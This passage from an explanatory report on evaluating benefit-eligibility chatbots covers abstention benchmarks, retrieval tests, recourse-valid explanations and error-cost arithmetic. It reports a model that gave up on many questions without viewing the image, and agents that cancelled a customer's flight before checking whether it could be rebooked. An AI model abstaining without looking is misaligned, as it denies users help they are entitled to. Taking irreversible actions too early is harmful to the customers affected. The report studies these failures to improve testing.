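Astra gave up on more than a third of the recognition questions, usually without viewing an image. This habit makes it look slightly better than Opus 5.5 on the insufficient-evidence questions, where giving up is the right answer. A chatbot that answers "I can't tell" before looking up the rule would do well on Farid's case for the same reason.

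*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight recent models on multiple-choice questions, sometimes replacing the correct option with a wrong one. The models abstained on between 0 and 63 per cent of questions when the correct option was present, and replacing it raised those rates by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points. ChatGPT Astra had the largest increase, from 63.0 to 74.1 per cent, a d′ of only about 0.3. However, the questions are difficult, so a model may reasonably be unsure even when the correct option is listed.

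Agents can also act too early. In *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), some agents cancelled a customer's flight before discovering they couldn't rebook it. The study used 263 pairs of tasks that differ by one change, such as a missing detail, so that an agent should complete one task and hold back on the other. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5 per cent of pairs, and 13 models scored below 50 per cent. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, have since had successors.

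An older and broader collection, *AbstentionBench*, mixes answerable and unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Using it, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that training models to reason made them abstain 24 per cent less on average. Collections like this cover many reasons for not answering, including false premises and outdated facts, but a benefits test mainly needs questions that leave out facts about the applicant or the rule.

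Offering an "I can't tell" option can distort the results. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) added "Cannot be determined" to questions that all had a correct answer. One small model chose it for 86.5 per cent of a set of science questions, and its accuracy fell by 49 points. Running the complete cases with and without the option would reveal any such distortion.

A tester can also check whether the model asks for the right fact. *Thomson* (2026) describes a legal test in which a goat has injured two farmhands, but the question leaves out which state's law applies and who owns the goat. The scoring gives more weight to spotting a missing fact than to avoiding unnecessary questions. A test based on Farid's case could similarly give credit for asking about his heating but not for asking his age.

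### Recall, search and the rule itself

Comparing a model's answers with and without the rule in the prompt can separate missing knowledge from faulty reasoning. Many chatbots also search for the rule, which can introduce other errors, so a tester can ask the model every question three times: with no supporting text, with whatever its search finds, and with the exact clauses that decide the case.

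| No text | With search | With the exact clauses | Likely source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The model has not stored or cannot recall the rule |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The search misses the clause, or the model overlooks it in what the search returns |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The search returns outdated or irrelevant text |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The model cannot apply the rule |

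A tester can check whether a model overlooks clauses in long texts by surrounding the deciding clauses with other material. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this for contracts and basketball transactions in *RGDT-Bench*. They gave models the relevant passages alone, then with similar but irrelevant ones, and then within longer extracts from documents.

Models often do much better when they can search for the relevant text. Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025), in *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, asked yes-or-no questions about housing law in American states. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, got 71.7 per cent right with retrieved statutes, 23.5 percentage points more than without them. *CLAIMGATE* (2026) checked 141 spoken claims against legal and clinical texts. The system gave 20 seriously wrong verdicts without retrieval and 5 with it. In its remaining errors with retrieval,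 it wrongly declined to give a verdict, and more than half of those followed a failed search.

Comparing a model's answers with and without the legal text is uninformative if the model already knows the law. In *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (2026), a model answered 92.7 per cent of exam questions correctly without any text and 94.3 per cent when given the right article. A test should therefore use obscure, recently changed or invented rules.

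A model can't recall the rules of an invented benefit, so it should say it doesn't know who qualifies unless the prompt describes them. Any definite answers it gives without that description show whether it tends to guess yes or no. If it tells two applicants, Ana and Ben, that they both qualify for an invented grant, it is guessing yes, and it may do the same for real benefits whose rules it only partly recalls.

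### A correct refusal with misleading advice

Irene earns €25,000, her rent includes heating, and she doesn't pay the supplement. A model tells her that she can't get the grant because her income is too high. A yes-or-no test would mark that answer correct. The reason is true, but it wrongly implies that she would qualify on a lower income. If she cuts her hours, earns €19,000 and applies again, the town will refuse her because of how she pays for heating.

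In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) tested 20 models for this failure. The main example concerns public housing in the United States, where a family is ineligible if its net assets are over $100,000 or if it owns a home that is suitable to live in. A family that fails both tests is refused, and Gemma-4-12B explains, citing the right regulation, that the family's assets are over the limit. The family brings its assets under the limit, reapplies, and is refused again because it owns a home.

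Arunkumar V calls an explanation recourse-valid if changing some of the facts it cites would turn the refusal into an approval, without changing what the person is asking for. A program can check this by trying the possible changes. When several reasons would each justify the refusal alone, the explanation has to cite at least one changeable fact from each. Irene's explanation has to cite her income and either her heating arrangement or the unpaid supplement. Citing one reason is enough only if it shares a fact with each of the others.

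The test has 420 refused requests, 60 from each of seven rule systems. Three cover SNAP, public housing and federal student aid, and the other four control access to computer systems. Half the requests have at least two reasons for refusal. Each model received the policy and the refusal and had to explain the decision in two to four sentences for an official log. On the requests with at least two reasons, the 11 small models, with 8 to 21 billion parameters, gave recourse-valid explanations 23 to 70 per cent of the time. The rate was 44 to 97 per cent for four medium-sized models and 92 to 99 per cent for five commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

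The results got worse as the number of independent reasons increased. The table gives the average percentage of recourse-valid explanations.

| Independent reasons | Small models | Small models, asked to name every rule | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 59 | 90 | 99 |
| Three | 33 | 71 | 98 |
| Four or more | 12 | 43 | 84 |

The short format accounts for some of the failures. Most of the small models did better when they could write to the applicant at any length, though asking them for every rule usually helped more. Without the policy, the medium-sized Gemma-4-31B's score fell from 97 to 58 per cent overall, and from 100 to 15 per cent on public housing.

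Even recourse-valid explanations may not contain usable advice, because the measure only requires that some change to the cited facts would work. When three small models had to tell applicants exactly what to change, following their advice led to approval only 17 to 21 per cent of the time. Sometimes no advice would help, because the applicant can't change the relevant fact, such as citizenship. The study did not measure whether models tell applicants when this is the case.

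Three models acting as judges rated the reasons as correct, with 4 or 5 points out of 5, in 84 to 89 per cent of explanations, and these ratings hardly distinguished valid explanations from invalid ones. The judges did better when asked whether changing the cited facts would get the request approved. On that question, GPT-6 Luna would rate a valid explanation above an invalid one about 97 per cent of the time.

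Zhao and colleagues applied a stricter measure to six models and found that 24.8 to 76.7 per cent of correct decisions, depending on the model, came with incomplete grounds. They count an explanation as incomplete even if it gives one sufficient reason and stops there. Stopping there is often fine for a judge but, as Irene's case shows, can mislead an applicant.

### What each error costs

A lean towards yes is not necessarily a fault. If p is the probability that someone qualifies, answering yes has the lower expected cost when

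p > cost of a false grant ÷ (cost of a false grant + cost of a false denial).

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells Ana she is ineligible, so she never applies and misses a €300 grant. It wrongly tells Ben he is eligible, so he wastes €30 worth of time on a hopeless application. Given these losses, the chatbot should encourage anyone with more than a 9 per cent chance of qualifying to apply, since 30 ÷ 330 is about 0.09. If the town instead pays grants based on the chatbot's answer and later reclaims the money, causing €600 worth of hardship, the threshold rises to 67 per cent.

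Asking a question also takes the applicant's time. If that time is worth €5 and the answer shows whether the person qualifies, then in the first situation it is worth asking whenever the chance of qualifying is between about 2 and 83 per cent. Above that, the chatbot should just tell the person to apply.

The table applies different costs to the three models from the earlier comparison, for 1,000 applicants of whom 900 qualify.

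| | Leans towards yes | Leans towards no | Always yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| False grants | 40 | 5 | 100 |
| False denials | 45 | 360 | 0 |
| Total cost if both errors cost 1 | 85 | 365 | 100 |
| Total cost if a false grant costs 10 | 445 | 410 | 1,000 |
| Total cost if a false denial costs 10 | 490 | 3,605 | 100 |

Each model is the cheapest of the three under one set of costs. The best criterion can also be calculated directly as

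c = ln[(ineligible share × cost of a false grant) ÷ (eligible share × cost of a false denial)] ÷ d′.

If 90 per cent of cases are eligible, false grants and false denials are equally bad, and d′ is 1.90, the best criterion is about −1.16. The model with a criterion of −0.70 should therefore grant more readily than it does. If a false grant is instead nine times as bad as a false denial, the best criterion is 0.

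Deciding how much weight to give each kind of error is harder than doing the arithmetic. Afane and colleagues note that a false denial leaves an unemployed person without income, while a false approval can leave someone in debt to the state. They also cite Michigan's automated unemployment system, which falsely accused more than 20,000 people of fraud. Many of them lost wages or tax refunds before the errors were discovered.

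Totals can also hide which people a model wrongly refuses. Simpson and colleagues argue that people who depend on an exemption are the most likely to be wrongly refused, because they can't qualify by the standard route. In the earlier example of 1,000 residents who meet the heating grant's conditions, only ten need Carla's exception. A model that wrongly refused only those ten would still be right for 99 per cent of the 960 eligible residents, so a test should report the results for people like Carla separately.
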